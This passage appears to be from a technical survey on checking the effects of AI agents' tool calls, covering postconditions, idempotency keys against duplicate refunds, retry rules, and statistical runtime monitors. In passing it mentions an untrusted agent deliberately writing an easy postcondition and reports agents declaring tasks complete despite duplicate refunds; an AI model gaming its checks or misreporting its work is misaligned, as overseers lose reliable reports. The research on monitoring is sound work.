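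*Contract2Tool* does measure errors in the contracts themselves. It gives a language model information about a tool and asks for the facts that the tool needs and the facts that it produces. The researchers compared the answers with correct contracts for 100 invented tools. They scored them with F1, which falls both when the model adds a wrong fact and when it leaves out a right one. A perfect score is 1.00. The first four rows average the results of several models:

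| Information given to the model | Preconditions, F1 | Effects, F1 | Whole contract correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the tool | 0.77 | 0.86 | 43% |
| Name and description | 0.72 | 0.86 | 44% |
| Also the form of inputs and outputs | 0.99 | 0.80 | 54% |
| Also the documentation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 51% |
| Documentation and past runs, Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 77% |

Documentation gave the models almost everything they needed for preconditions, but they scored lower on effects with it than with the tool's name alone. One reason is that documentation may describe an output in terms that suit a human reader. For a calendar search, several models inferred that the tool produces a list of events, but the correct contract named the identifier of one particular event, which the next tool needed. Records of the state before and after a call showed that identifier directly.

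The last row is for one strong model, so the past runs do not account for all of the improvement over the row above. A fairer comparison uses Claude Opus 4.8 throughout. The researchers used its contracts to choose which tool to show an agent at each of 283 steps. The agent saw the right tool at 84.1% of the steps with contracts based on documentation, and at every step with contracts based on past runs.

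Agents completed 98.0% of 102 multi-step tasks with the contracts the model wrote, 99.0% with the correct contracts, and 77.5% when they could see all 100 tools. The model's contracts were good enough for choosing tools, even though 23% of them were not exactly right.

Checking the result of an action requires more detail than Contract2Tool's effects provide, because they are labels from a fixed list, such as "event updated". The equivalent for a refund would be "refund issued", which is true whether the customer receives 40.00 or 0.40. The experiment also used simulated tool replies and mostly successful runs, so it doesn't show how well a model would describe the side effects and errors of a real payment service.

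Contract2Tool recommends that people review contracts for high-risk actions such as sending, sharing or deleting. Reviewers can do this partly by running the draft postcondition on examples with known answers. For order 1007, these should include a correct refund and faulty refunds, such as a duplicate.

These examples won't reveal that the model misread the order number, so the reviewer should also compare the draft with the customer's original message. (An agent that is not trusted might write an easy postcondition on purpose.)

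## What if the reply is lost, late or only partly true?

Even with a good postcondition, an agent may not know what to do next if a tool does not reply. Suppose it asks the payment service to refund 40.00 on order 1007 and gets a timeout, an error meaning that no reply arrived within a set time. The request may never have reached the service, or the service may have paid the refund and its reply was lost. The agent should repeat the request in the first case, but in the second a repeat would bring the refund to 80.00.

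A lost, late or partly true reply leaves the outcome ambiguous, meaning that the agent cannot tell from the reply whether the action took effect. Programmers of payment systems and databases have dealt with such outcomes for decades. Square, a payment company, warns developers that a payment can succeed just before the connection fails. The shop's program never receives the confirmation, so it sends the request again and charges the customer twice. Brooker (2014) suspected that no general method can make every kind of action happen exactly once, and recommended designing actions so that repeating them does no harm.

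Timeouts are rare in some kinds of work. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied six developers' coding agents over three months and found that 81 of 52,953 shell commands, or about one in 650, hit a time limit. At least 27 of the 81 were loops the agent wrote to wait for other work. But a single repeated payment can do more harm than hundreds of slow commands.

### Two situations that look the same

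Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, gives a formal statement of the problem. Let h and h′ be two possible histories, such as "the refund went through" and "the refund did not go through". Γ(h) is everything the agent can observe through the tool after history h, and A(h) is the set of next steps that would be safe. The agent is in trouble when both of these hold:

```
Γ(h) = Γ(h′)
A(h) ∩ A(h′) = ∅
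```

The first line means that the two histories look identical to the agent. The second means that no next step is safe in both. A stronger model may be better at guessing which history is more likely, but it cannot guarantee the right step in both because it can't tell them apart.

There are two cures, and each breaks one of the lines:

- Make the histories look different. If the agent can query the order, it sees a refunded total of 40.00 in one history and 0.00 in the other.
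- Make one next step safe in both. If the service ignores repeats of a request it has already carried out, the agent can send the request again without knowing what happened to the first one.

The second line is a strict condition. If the shop allows the agent to wait or ask a colleague, that step may be safe in both histories, although the customer still has no answer. *FinalityBench* (2026) contains 45 pairs of payment cases built around this situation. In each pair, four systems show the same information and an authoritative query returns "unknown", but one payment will later settle and the other will fail. Waiting may be the best first move in both cases.

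### Testing the two cures

Wang built AFT-Bench to measure how much the tool's interface matters. Each comparison keeps the task, the starting data, the fault and the model the same and changes only what the interface offers. Three models took part: Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the average results for the faults closest to the refund problem:

| Fault | What the better interface offered | Result | 95% range |
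|---|---|---|---|
| The reply went missing after the action took effect | protection against repeated effects | duplicates fell by 56.9 points | 37.5 to 76.4 |
| The data or the agent's permission changed before the action | conditions that block an out-of-date action | unsafe changes fell by 50.0 points | 30.6 to 68.1 |
| The reply was wrong about the outcome | a check of the postcondition | wrong final claims fell by 27.8 points | 18.1 to 37.5 |

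The 27.8-point reduction is an average of very different results. The check reduced wrong claims by 47.9 points for DeepSeek and 35.4 for Qwen, but did not reduce them for GPT. GPT received the evidence from the check, but it already reported cautiously and so avoided the wrong claims that the check was meant to prevent. Protection against repeats also helped GPT less than it helped the other two models.

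In a smaller test, the action was only partly complete but the reply overstated what it had done. Checking increased the share of correct final claims by 51.9 percentage points across 27 comparisons. Wang also repeated the tests of duplicates and unsafe changes with a real SQLite database. The weaker interfaces produced nine duplicates and three unsafe changes, and the better ones produced none.

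Wang designed the tasks to trigger the faults, so all these figures measure what happens once a fault has occurred, not how often a shop would benefit.

### Late, partial and conflicting changes

A query can return out-of-date data. Many services store several copies of their data and update them one after another, an arrangement called eventual consistency. The copies eventually agree, but a query made just after the refund may reach one that still shows 0.00. If the delay is λ seconds, a query at time t shows only the changes made before t − λ. With a delay of 120 seconds, a refund made at 12:00 does not appear until 12:02, so an agent that checks at 12:01 gets a false alarm.

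An action with several parts can also stop partway. The service may create the refund record without updating the order's total, or complete only two of the three refunds in a batch. Repeating the whole batch would duplicate the two that worked, so the agent should request only the missing one. It can tell which one is missing only if the postcondition covers each part.

In a conflicting write, someone else changes the data after the agent has read it. The agent may read that order 1007 has 40.00 left to refund just before a colleague refunds the same 40.00. A service can guard against this by giving each order a version number and accepting a change only if the agent supplies the current one. An agent that supplies an old number gets a clear refusal and should read the order again before deciding whether a refund is still due.

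### Checking before a retry

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, by Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, puts a wrapper around each tool that checks the postcondition before it repeats a call. The published algorithm, lightly reformatted, is:

```
 1  execute(action, key)
 2  for i = 1 to N:
 3      response = get_response(action)
 4      if response is SUCCESS: return success
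 5      if response is FAILURE: return failure
 6      if response is AMBIGUOUS:
 7          wait(backoff(i))
 8          result = verify(current state)
 9          if result is TRUE: return success
10          if result is UNKNOWN: continue
11          if result is FALSE: execute(action, key)
12  return failure
```

Line 1 sends the refund request with an idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognise a repeated request. Line 2 limits the number of rounds, and line 3 reads the reply. If the reply is a clear success or failure, lines 4 and 5 pass it on and the procedure ends.

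After a timeout, the wrapper goes to line 6. It waits in line 7 to give slow updates time to appear, then queries the order in line 8. If the refund is there, line 9 returns success without paying again. If the verdict is unknown, line 10 starts another round without repeating the request. Line 11 sends the request again, with the same key, only if the verdict is false. If the rounds run out, line 12 returns failure.

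One of the algorithm's two weaknesses is that line 4 accepts any reply of "success" without a check, so it would miss a refund of 0.40 or a batch that was only partly complete. *RECEIPT* tested 156 commands that ask a question before they act, in a setting where nobody could answer. Of these, 18 (11.5%) returned the code for success without doing what they were supposed to do, including a Docker clean-up command that removed nothing.

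The other weakness is that if line 11 sends a request in the last round, the loop stops and line 12 returns "failure" without reading the reply. With N = 1, this happens to every retry, including those that work. The code also returns "failure" when the last verdict is unknown. An agent that receives this answer may try to refund the customer another way. The remedy is to check the order once more after the loop and return "unknown" if the result is still unclear.

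The paper's key is computed from the agent's identity, the type of action, its details and a block of time. If the customer is due two separate refunds of 40.00 on the same order, both requests may fall into the same block and get the same key, and the service would ignore the second. If the agent repeats a call after the block has ended, the key changes and no longer protects against a duplicate. A number assigned to each intended refund would avoid both problems.

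### What the wrapper achieved

The team compared the wrapper with an agent that retried without checking. In one task the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. In the other it had to record an invoice. Each method ran 25 times on each task at each of three fault levels, for a total of 300 runs. At the high level, each call had a 35% chance of a timeout, a 25% chance that its effect would appear late, and smaller chances of partial success and conflict.

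| Task and fault level | Runs with duplicates, no check | Runs with duplicates, wrapper | Correct final state, no check | Correct final state, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Customer, medium | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Customer, high | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Invoice, low | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Invoice, medium | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
| Invoice, high | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

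The invoice rows show why a correct final state is not enough. Without the check, 96% of runs at the high fault level ended in the right state, but 76% had repeated an action on the way.

The comparison favors the wrapper, because the prompt for the other agent told it to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys, which few people would do deliberately. The paper describes the reduction in duplicates as significant in every setting, but in the customer task at the low and medium levels it narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. Both methods used the same small model, Gemini Flash-Lite.

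A separate experiment compared three methods on the customer task at the medium level:

| Method | Correct final state | Runs with duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | about 58% | about 42% |
| Check, but never retry | about 80% | about 20% |
| Check, then retry if needed | about 72% | about 28% |

Checking without retrying did at least as well as the full method. The difference between the last two rows may be chance, but the result suggests that most of the benefit came from the check. The simulation may have made retries look less useful than they are. Its timeouts occurred after the service had started or finished the action, so retries may rarely have been necessary.

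### When the request is still on its way

An accurate check can still lead to a duplicate refund. If the first request is stuck in a queue, the order correctly shows a refund of 0.00, so the agent sends a second request, and then the first one arrives.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking alone cannot solve this problem when the service does not accept idempotency keys and sets no limit on how long a request may take. If a refund request is lost, the only way to complete the refund is to send another request, so a method that guarantees completion within T minutes must send one in that time. But if the original request is only delayed and takes effect after those T minutes, every query until then gives the same answer as if it had been lost. The method therefore sends a second request in this case too, and the customer is paid twice.

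If requests can never take longer than a known time Δ, the agent can wait for Δ + λ and then check. Li notes that few services document such a limit.

Li tested nine recent models on Limbo, a set of six simulated services for jobs such as billing, email and software releases. Six of the models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, form the stronger group:

| What happened to the request | Runs in which the stronger models caused a duplicate |
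|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply went missing | 0.5% |
| It took effect, but the reply was a server error | 8% |
| It took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice and the reply was "success" | 74% |

Strong models therefore handle the textbook case well, because they check before they retry and the check finds the completed action. Checking before retrying fails when the request is late. In the last row, no error prompts a check, and the damage is done before the agent could act.

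Li also tested the verify-before-retry method with four models, and their success rates barely changed. GPT-6 Sol completed the task without duplicates in 79% of faulty runs on its own and in 78% with the method. The weaker MAI-Code-1.1-Flash went from 59% to 62%. This suggests that the large gains in the 300-run experiment depended on using an agent that did not check for itself. Software that automatically repeated failed requests before the model saw the error cut the average success rate from 72% to 50%.

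Being able to check could even increase duplicates. The stronger models caused duplicates in 28% of faulty runs when they could query up-to-date records and 31% when the records lagged behind, but only 13% when they had no way to check. Without a query, they usually asked a human operator. When available, this operator always knew the truth. Real colleagues often don't, so asking may help less in practice. In another test, GPT-6 Sol received a message from a protective program saying that the program would verify before any repeat. The model then asked for help less often, and its rate of duplicates from late requests rose from 50% to 71%.

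In 90% of the 1,279 runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so people reading its reports would rarely have found out about the duplicate.

### How an idempotency key works

An idempotency key makes it harmless to repeat a request when the first one is late. Suppose the agent sends a refund request with the key "refund-1007-A". The service stores the key with the result. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result without paying again. It doesn't matter which request arrives first, because only one can take effect.

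Some actions need no key because repeating them changes nothing. Setting an order's status to "refunded" twice has the same result as setting it once. Adding 40.00 to the refunded total does need a key, because repeating it would make the total 40.00 too high.

According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the payment service returns an error if a program reuses a key with different details, such as another amount. Keys can expire once they are at least 24 hours old, and Stripe treats a request with an expired key as new. An agent that resumes a task two days later therefore cannot rely on the old key and has to look up the payment before retrying.

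Li measured the effect of making every service in Limbo accept keys. Averaged over four models, duplicates from late requests fell from 61% to 9%, and duplicates from double delivery fell from 74% to 7%. The agents attached keys in 98% of faulty runs without further help. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry. When agents reused the original key for a late request, none of the 432 retries caused a duplicate.

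Waiting was a good substitute for keys only when the delay was short and predictable. When every late request took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking gave 99% success. But when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a one-hour wait gave only 84%, while keys gave 92% with hardly any waiting.

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, give a rule for when a retry is justified. Either a valid key must protect it, or the agent must have proof that the first request has ended without an effect and cannot take effect later. A query that merely finds no refund is not such proof. Applied to order 1007, their scoring gives these final refunds:

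| Agent's next step | First request failed for good | First request still on its way | Refund made, but the query is out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 40.00 | 40.00 | 40.00 |
| Retry with a new key or none | 40.00 | 80.00 | 80.00 |
| Leave the matter open | 0.00 | 40.00 | 40.00 |

Only the first row is right in every column. The second row is sometimes right by luck, so a test that checks only the final refund can reward an unsafe retry.

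Models can also pick the wrong key. Liu and colleagues gave three versions of GPT-5.6 the correct key and, in some prompts, a second key that offered no protection. GPT-5.6 Luna used the correct key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt described the second key as a "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when the description was "Alternative key string". The Sol and Terra versions always chose correctly. It is safer for the program around the model to store the key and attach it to every retry, so that the choice never depends on the prompt's wording.

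A key prevents a second refund, but the postcondition check is still needed. If the service misreads the amount and pays 0.40, a retry with the same key will return the same wrong result.

### Is a retry worth the risk?

Without a key, the agent has to weigh a duplicate against an omission. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that the refund went through, a duplicate costs the shop 100 and an omission costs it 20. (The cost of a duplicate depends partly on whether the shop can get the money back.) If a retry always works, the expected costs are:

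```
retry:         0.3 × 100 = 30
do not retry:  0.7 × 20  = 14
```

The agent should not retry, even though the refund probably failed. If p is the chance that the refund went through, retrying is cheaper on average only when p × 100 is less than (1 − p) × 20, so p must be below 1/6, or about 17%. The answer depends on the costs. If the action were a reminder email and a duplicate cost only 5, retrying would cost 1.5 on average and would be the better choice.

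A query can lower the cost, but only if it is likely to find a refund that went through. Suppose the agent queries the order and retries if it sees no refund. A duplicate then occurs only when the refund went through and the query missed it:

| Next step | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Retry without checking | 30 |
| Do not retry | 14 |
| Check first; the query misses 10% of completed or pending refunds | 0.3 × 0.1 × 100 = 3 |
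| Check first; the query misses 50% of them | 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15 |
| Retry with a working idempotency key | 0 |

In the two checking rows, the 0.3 includes refunds that are still on their way. If the query misses more than about 47% of them, checking and then retrying is worse than leaving the refund alone. Li's late requests are an example. A working key removes the cost of a duplicate, so the agent can retry whatever the value of p.

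### Tests that cover only one possibility

A benchmark has to include both timeouts where the action took effect and timeouts where it didn't, or it will reward models for always retrying or never retrying. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on 12 tasks such as issuing refunds and making bookings. The first attempt at the main action returned an unclear status. The action had taken effect in one version of the test but not in the other.

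The models completed 67 of 180 runs when the action had taken effect, almost as many as the 70 of 180 they completed with ordinary replies. They completed only 14 when it had not. The unclear reply appeared in 310 runs, and in 235 of those the models neither queried the action nor retried it successfully, though the tool may have rejected some attempts. Those 235 runs reached the goal in 52 of 119 cases when the action had taken effect and in none of 116 when it hadn't. A test that covered only actions that had taken effect would have missed this difference. Stronger models would probably do better, since many of these were weak and three of the 15 completed no tasks even with ordinary replies.

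*BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds faults to existing benchmarks and measures how well agents recover. In its set-up, a call that times out or returns a server error never runs, so the records stay unchanged. A retry after a timeout therefore cannot create a duplicate, and the benchmark cannot distinguish an agent that checks the records before retrying from one that simply retries.

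This limits what its results mean for payments. In one test, telling a small Qwen model which recovery steps tend to work raised its completion rate from 20.1% to 36.9%, but the test does not show whether the model's retries would be safe on a live system. Chen and colleagues also use these faults to train models. Their reward falls when an agent repeats the same call many times, and they acknowledge that training for persistence could lead to too many retries on real services. But a single retry after a timeout never does harm in this training, so a model could learn that such retries are always safe. The set-up could avoid this by carrying out some timed-out calls before returning the error.

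## How can an effect be checked when the outcome depends on chance?

The right check depends on where chance enters. If an action has several acceptable results, the postcondition can list them. If a sensor sometimes misreports the result, the verifier has to estimate the probability that the action worked. If a robot or service is only expected to succeed most of the time, one failure is weak evidence of a fault, so the verifier has to check the success rate over a series of attempts.

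### Several acceptable outcomes

An agent that handles the same complaint twice may refund the customer's card one time and issue a voucher the next, and the shop may be happy with either. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) describes contracts for business agents that name a class of acceptable outcomes instead of a single expected result. The class can include handing the case to a person, and any member of it satisfies the contract. For order 1007 the list might be:

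- The refunded total rises by exactly 40.00, and no voucher exists.
- One voucher for 40.00 exists, and the refunded total has not changed.
- A colleague has the case, with no refund and no voucher.

Each entry also states what must not have happened. Without that part, the postcondition "40.00 refunded or a 40.00 voucher issued" would be true even if the agent did both and gave away 80.00.

The verifier doesn't need probabilities, because it can check which outcome occurred. Comparing a run with one earlier run instead of a list would often reject good work, since fault-free runs in Kraishan's experiment ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. But an agent that passed every case to a colleague would always satisfy this contract. The shop would have to allow handing off only in certain cases, such as a missing receipt, or monitor how often the agent does it.

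### A sensor that is sometimes wrong

Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a part in 90% of attempts. Its sensor reports "held" in 95% of cases where the gripper holds the part, and in 10% of cases where it doesn't. In 1,000 attempts, the average results would be:

| | Sensor reports "held" | Sensor reports "not held" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part held | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Part not held | 10 | 90 | 100 |

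The sensor reports "not held" 135 times, but the gripper has the part in 45 of those cases, so a single "not held" report leaves a 33% chance that the part is held. A "held" report is much more reliable, since it is correct in 855 of 865 cases, or 99%.

A second reading helps. "Not held" is 18 times as likely when the part is missing as when it is there (0.90 / 0.05), so each such report divides the odds by 18:

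```
before any report:       9 to 1     90% chance that the part is held
after one "not held":    1 to 2     33%
after two "not held":    1 to 36    about 3%
```

The last line is correct only if the errors in the two readings are independent. If dirt on the sensor caused the first wrong report, it will probably cause a second, and the chance may stay near 33% however often the robot looks. A different kind of sensor, such as a scale, would add more information. ConditionNET's rule of waiting for eight anomalous frames in a row has the same weakness, because frames from one camera share many of their errors.

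The verifier still has to turn the probability into a verdict. It could return true above 95%, false below 5% and unknown in between. After one "not held" report it would return unknown, which would prompt another check, and after a second it would return false. The right thresholds depend on how the robot acts on the verdict. If it responds to "false" by opening its gripper, a 3% chance of dropping a glass bottle may be too high.

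### When only a success rate is promised

Now suppose the sensor is perfect, but the supplier promises only that the gripper works 90% of the time. One failure is no evidence of a fault, since a normal gripper fails once in ten attempts. A success is also only weak evidence that the gripper works as promised. It takes 29 successes in a row to establish with 95% confidence that the success rate is at least 90%, because a gripper with a rate of exactly 90% would succeed 29 times in a row only 4.7% of the time.

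*AgentAssay* (2026) applies the same reasoning to tests of agents before release. An agent passes only if the lower end of a confidence interval for its success rate, calculated from repeated runs, reaches the required rate. An agent that succeeds in 19 of 20 runs has an observed success rate of 95%, but the one-sided 95% confidence interval starts at about 78%, so the agent would not pass a 90% requirement.

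Once the gripper is in use, the aim is to notice quickly if it gets worse. The statistician Abraham Wald published a test for this kind of problem in 1945. It compares two explanations after every attempt, here a normal success rate of 90% and a degraded rate of 60%. The score starts at 0, and each result changes it by the logarithm of how much more likely that result is from a degraded gripper:

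```
failure:        ln(0.40 / 0.10)  =  +1.386
success:        ln(0.60 / 0.90)  =  -0.405

sound alarm at  ln(0.95 / 0.05)  =  +2.944
accept normal at                    -2.944
```

The two limits come from the chosen error rates. This test allows a 5% chance of an alarm for a normal gripper and a 5% chance of accepting a degraded one. Two straight failures give 2.773, which is just short of the alarm, and a third gives 4.159. A success in between delays the alarm but doesn't prevent it:

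| Attempt | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | failure | 1.386 |
| 2 | success | 0.981 |
| 3 | failure | 2.367 |
| 4 | failure | 3.753, alarm |

Eight straight successes bring the score to −3.244, so the test accepts the gripper as normal. By Wald's approximation, the test takes an average of about 9 attempts to detect a degraded gripper and about 12 to accept a normal one.

Deciding as the results arrive usually takes fewer attempts than fixing the number in advance. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives an example that tests a success rate of 85% against one of 95%. Wald's method, which decides as the results arrive, needs about 58 sessions, compared with 184 under a standard fixed-size calculation.

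The test distinguishes only between the success rates defined as normal and degraded, and a gripper whose rate has slipped to 80% matches neither. That gripper's score falls by 0.047 per attempt on average, so the test will accept it more often than it raises an alarm. A factory that needs to detect a drop to 80% has to put that figure into the test and wait longer for a result.

### Looking after every attempt

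Many statistical tests assume that you look at the data only once, after a number of attempts chosen in advance. Suppose a shop instead tests each day's refunds separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each day. Over 20 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If the shop tests the running total each day, the tests share much of their data, so the risk rises more slowly, but it keeps rising. Bhardwaj and colleagues give the example of a team that watches a reliability dashboard and releases its system as soon as the number looks good.

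The error rates of Wald's test account for checking the results after every attempt, but only until the test reaches its first decision. If a monitor starts a new test each time it accepts the gripper as normal, each new test adds another chance of a false alarm, and over a long enough period a false alarm becomes almost certain.

A different rule can limit the risk over all looks together. It treats every attempt as a bet with imaginary money, starting with 1. A failure multiplies the money by 4 (0.40 / 0.10) and a success multiplies it by 2/3 (0.60 / 0.90). If the gripper is normal, the average factor is:

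```
0.1 × 4  +  0.9 × 2/3  =  0.4 + 0.6  =  1
```

The money therefore cannot grow on average. Ville's inequality limits the chance of it ever reaching 20 to 1 in 20, or 5%, even if the betting never stops. Two straight failures bring the money to 16 and a third brings it to 64, so an alarm at 20 again takes three failures. This is Wald's test without the lower limit and with a slightly higher alarm level.

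*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, October 2026) uses such bets on systems that move gradually towards a goal. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value. A supermartingale certificate is a number calculated from the system's state that should behave this way, or fall at a required average rate, if the system works as designed.

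In one example, a robot starts 10 units from its target. At each step it moves 0.01 forwards or slips 0.01 back. If it slips in a quarter of its steps, the distance falls by 0.005 per step on average, so the distance itself can serve as the certificate. On an unexpectedly steep slope the robot slips more often, and the distance may stop falling.

A single slip is normal, so the monitor collects evidence. A slip scores +0.75 and a forward step −0.25, which averages zero when a quarter of the steps are slips. Before each step the monitor chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1, using only past observations, and afterwards it updates its money:

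```
new money = old money × (1 + λ × score)
```

With λ = 0.5, each slip multiplies the money by 1.375 and each forward step multiplies it by 0.875. The alarm sounds when the money reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm. For δ = 0.05, this threshold is again 20.

A long normal period uses up most of the money, so later failures take longer to raise the alarm. After 27 successes and 3 failures, the gripper's balance would be down to about 0.001, and raising the alarm would take eight straight failures. The October monitor therefore keeps some of its starting money in reserve and opens new accounts at intervals. In one schedule, the first account gets 61% of the money and the second gets 15%. The second account is unaffected by earlier losses, but it has to grow about 130-fold to set off the alarm by itself.

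Giacobbe and colleagues tested three ways of choosing the stake: from all stored observations equally, mainly from recent ones, or mainly from those made in similar states. Each system below ran 50 times with a fault, and the figure in brackets is the median number of observations before the alarm:

| Fault | All observations | Recent ones | Similar states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building loses 8% of its heating | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
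| Building loses 12% of its heating | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Controller loses 5% of its force | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Controller loses 20% of its force | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

The heating fault mattered only in some states, so detecting it depended on comparing similar states. The 5% loss of force affected every step, yet each monitor missed it in more than half of the runs. A limit on false alarms does not ensure that a monitor will detect a fault, especially a small one.

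Giacobbe and colleagues also prove that about 48/ε² observations are enough for the alarm to sound with 95% probability (for δ = 0.05), if the average score during a fault is at least ε and the monitor has an account with all its starting money and a suitable stake. For ε = 0.1, that is 4,800 observations, which a robot may make in minutes but a shop with 20 refunds a day would need eight months to collect.

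Some monitors for language-model agents use the same mathematics. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes E-valuator, which uses a verifier to score each step of a run. E-valuator then compares how likely those scores are in successful and unsuccessful runs. The 5% limit would hold for runs of any length if the true likelihoods were known. In practice, E-valuator estimates them from past runs, so the guarantee is weaker and depends on those runs being a good sample.

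*Learn then Bet* (2026) takes the false-alarm limit into account when training its monitor. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of programming tasks, stopping unpromising runs of a small Ministral model early reduced the text the model processed and produced by 34.46%. The share of finished outputs that were correct rose from 18.33% to 21.59%. The false-positive rate was 13.64%, meaning the monitor flagged about one in seven runs that would have succeeded. That rate may be acceptable for a coding task that somebody can restart, but less so for a refund that is stopped partway through.

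### A contract that allows for failure

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, puts the success rate into the contract. Hard constraints must hold at every step, such as never refunding more than the customer paid. Soft constraints may fail briefly, such as keeping a polite tone. An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies its contract if, in sessions of a given length that start with the preconditions true, both of these hold:

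- With probability at least p, every hard constraint holds at every step.
- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft constraints satisfied falls below 1 − δ, it is back to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

(This δ is a tolerated share of broken soft constraints, not the false-alarm limit of the betting monitor.)

Suppose there are ten soft constraints, with p = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and k = 2. One broken soft constraint is always acceptable. If two are broken at step 5, at least one must hold again by step 7. If the session ends at step 6 with both still broken, the session fails, because the time for recovery ends with the session.

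A "hard" constraint can still fail in up to 5% of sessions under this definition. The two guarantees are separate, so the share of sessions that satisfy both could be as low as 90%. *AgentAssay* restates the definition more loosely, with k as the number of consecutive observations used to measure the success rate, so a reported value of k means little unless the reader knows which version was used.

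The contract does not state an action's postcondition separately. Bhardwaj defines the postcondition as the set of final states in which all the invariants hold, and an invariant is a condition on every state. "The refunded total is 40.00" cannot be a hard invariant, because it is false before the refund. The shop would have to write something like "if the agent has marked the refund as complete, the refunded total has risen by 40.00". Without such a clause, an agent that never issued the refund could satisfy the contract.

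Allowing time for recovery makes the promised rate much easier to reach. If each step complies with probability 99%, independently, the chance of 100 compliant steps is only 37%. If the system also repairs 95% of violations in time, the chance that no violation goes unrepaired is at least:

```
1 - 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.95
```

The 95% is a weaker result than the 37%, because sessions with repaired violations count as successes. It applies only to soft constraints, so a payment to the wrong person remains a breach even if the shop gets the money back.

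In 1,980 test sessions with seven models, the contracts detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed. That comparison mostly shows the value of having any monitor, because, as Bhardwaj and colleagues later acknowledged, an agent without a contract had no way to report such violations.

### Do failures come together?

Bhardwaj multiplies success rates to estimate the reliability of a chain of agents. Five agents that each succeed 95% of the time, with four handoffs that each succeed 98% of the time, give 0.95^5 × 0.98^4, or 71.4%. Multiplying assumes that if a handoff was correct, the later agent's success does not depend on what happened inside an earlier one. The first paper stated this assumption without testing it. The successor, published in August 2026, tests it and offers guarantees that hold without it.

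For a task of 20 steps, each with a 99% chance of success, the assumption makes little difference:

| How failures are related | Chance that all 20 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| They are independent | 0.99^20 = 82% |
| No two ever occur in the same run | 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 80% |
| They always occur together | 99% |

The second row is the worst case because each failure spoils a different run. All 20 steps therefore succeed in at least 80% of runs, however the failures depend on one another. This lower bound is useful only when the steps are very reliable. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the bound is zero, while independent steps would all succeed in 12% of runs.

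In a chain of steps, failures that tend to occur together spoil fewer runs than independent failures at the same rate, but they make a backup less useful. If two verifiers each miss 10% of wrong refunds, both miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but up to 10% if they tend to miss the same ones.

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often two copies of the same small Mistral model failed the same tasks, using 6,000 retail and finance tasks scored by ordinary code. One copy failed 39.4% of the tasks and the other 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed 14.6% of the tasks, but both failed 36.3%. Of the tasks that at least one copy failed, both failed 90.0%.

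The second copy worked from the first one's output, so some errors probably spread to the second. This does not fully explain the overlap, which was still 83% in a separate test where the agents never saw each other's work. Replacing the second copy with a model from another company reduced the overlap from 90% to 79%, so most failures still coincided, perhaps because some tasks were hard for both models. Whether the replacement came from the same company or another one made no consistent difference.

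The paper also offers a middle course between assuming independence and assuming nothing. It measures how often groups of agents succeed together and calculates the lowest success rate consistent with those measurements. For four copies of one model on 717 tasks, measuring single agents and pairs gave a guaranteed success rate of 24.6% for the whole group. Adding groups of three raised the guaranteed rate to 41.2%, still below the observed rate of 53.3%.

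### Predicting trouble from past runs

A postcondition check can run only after the action, but *Pro²Guard* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses past runs to estimate the chance of trouble before it happens. Its monitor describes each moment as a state, which is a combination of a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether a fork is in the microwave and whether the microwave is on. The monitor counts how often the agent moved from one state to another, adds a small amount to the count of every possible move so that unrecorded moves do not get a probability of zero, and converts the counts into probabilities. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one.

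Take a shop whose records show that 10% of refund requests get an unclear reply and the rest finish without a duplicate. After an unclear reply, the next step leads to a duplicate refund in 24% of cases, settles the matter in 56% and leaves it unclear in 20%. If h is the chance that an unclear reply eventually leads to a duplicate, then:

```
h = 0.24 + 0.20 × h,  so  h = 0.30
risk at the start = 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03
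```

If the limit is 5%, the monitor lets the agent send the request but intervenes after an unclear reply, before there is a duplicate. In Wang and colleagues' example, the risk of running the microwave with a fork inside is 4% at the start and 34% once the fork is in. When it intervenes, the monitor can stop the agent, ask the user or tell the agent to reconsider.

They tested it on simulated household tasks and compared it with AgentSpec, which enforces fixed rules:

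| Monitor | Runs that became unsafe | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| AgentSpec | 19.79% | 59.38% |
| Stop at a predicted risk of 10% | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Stop at 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% |
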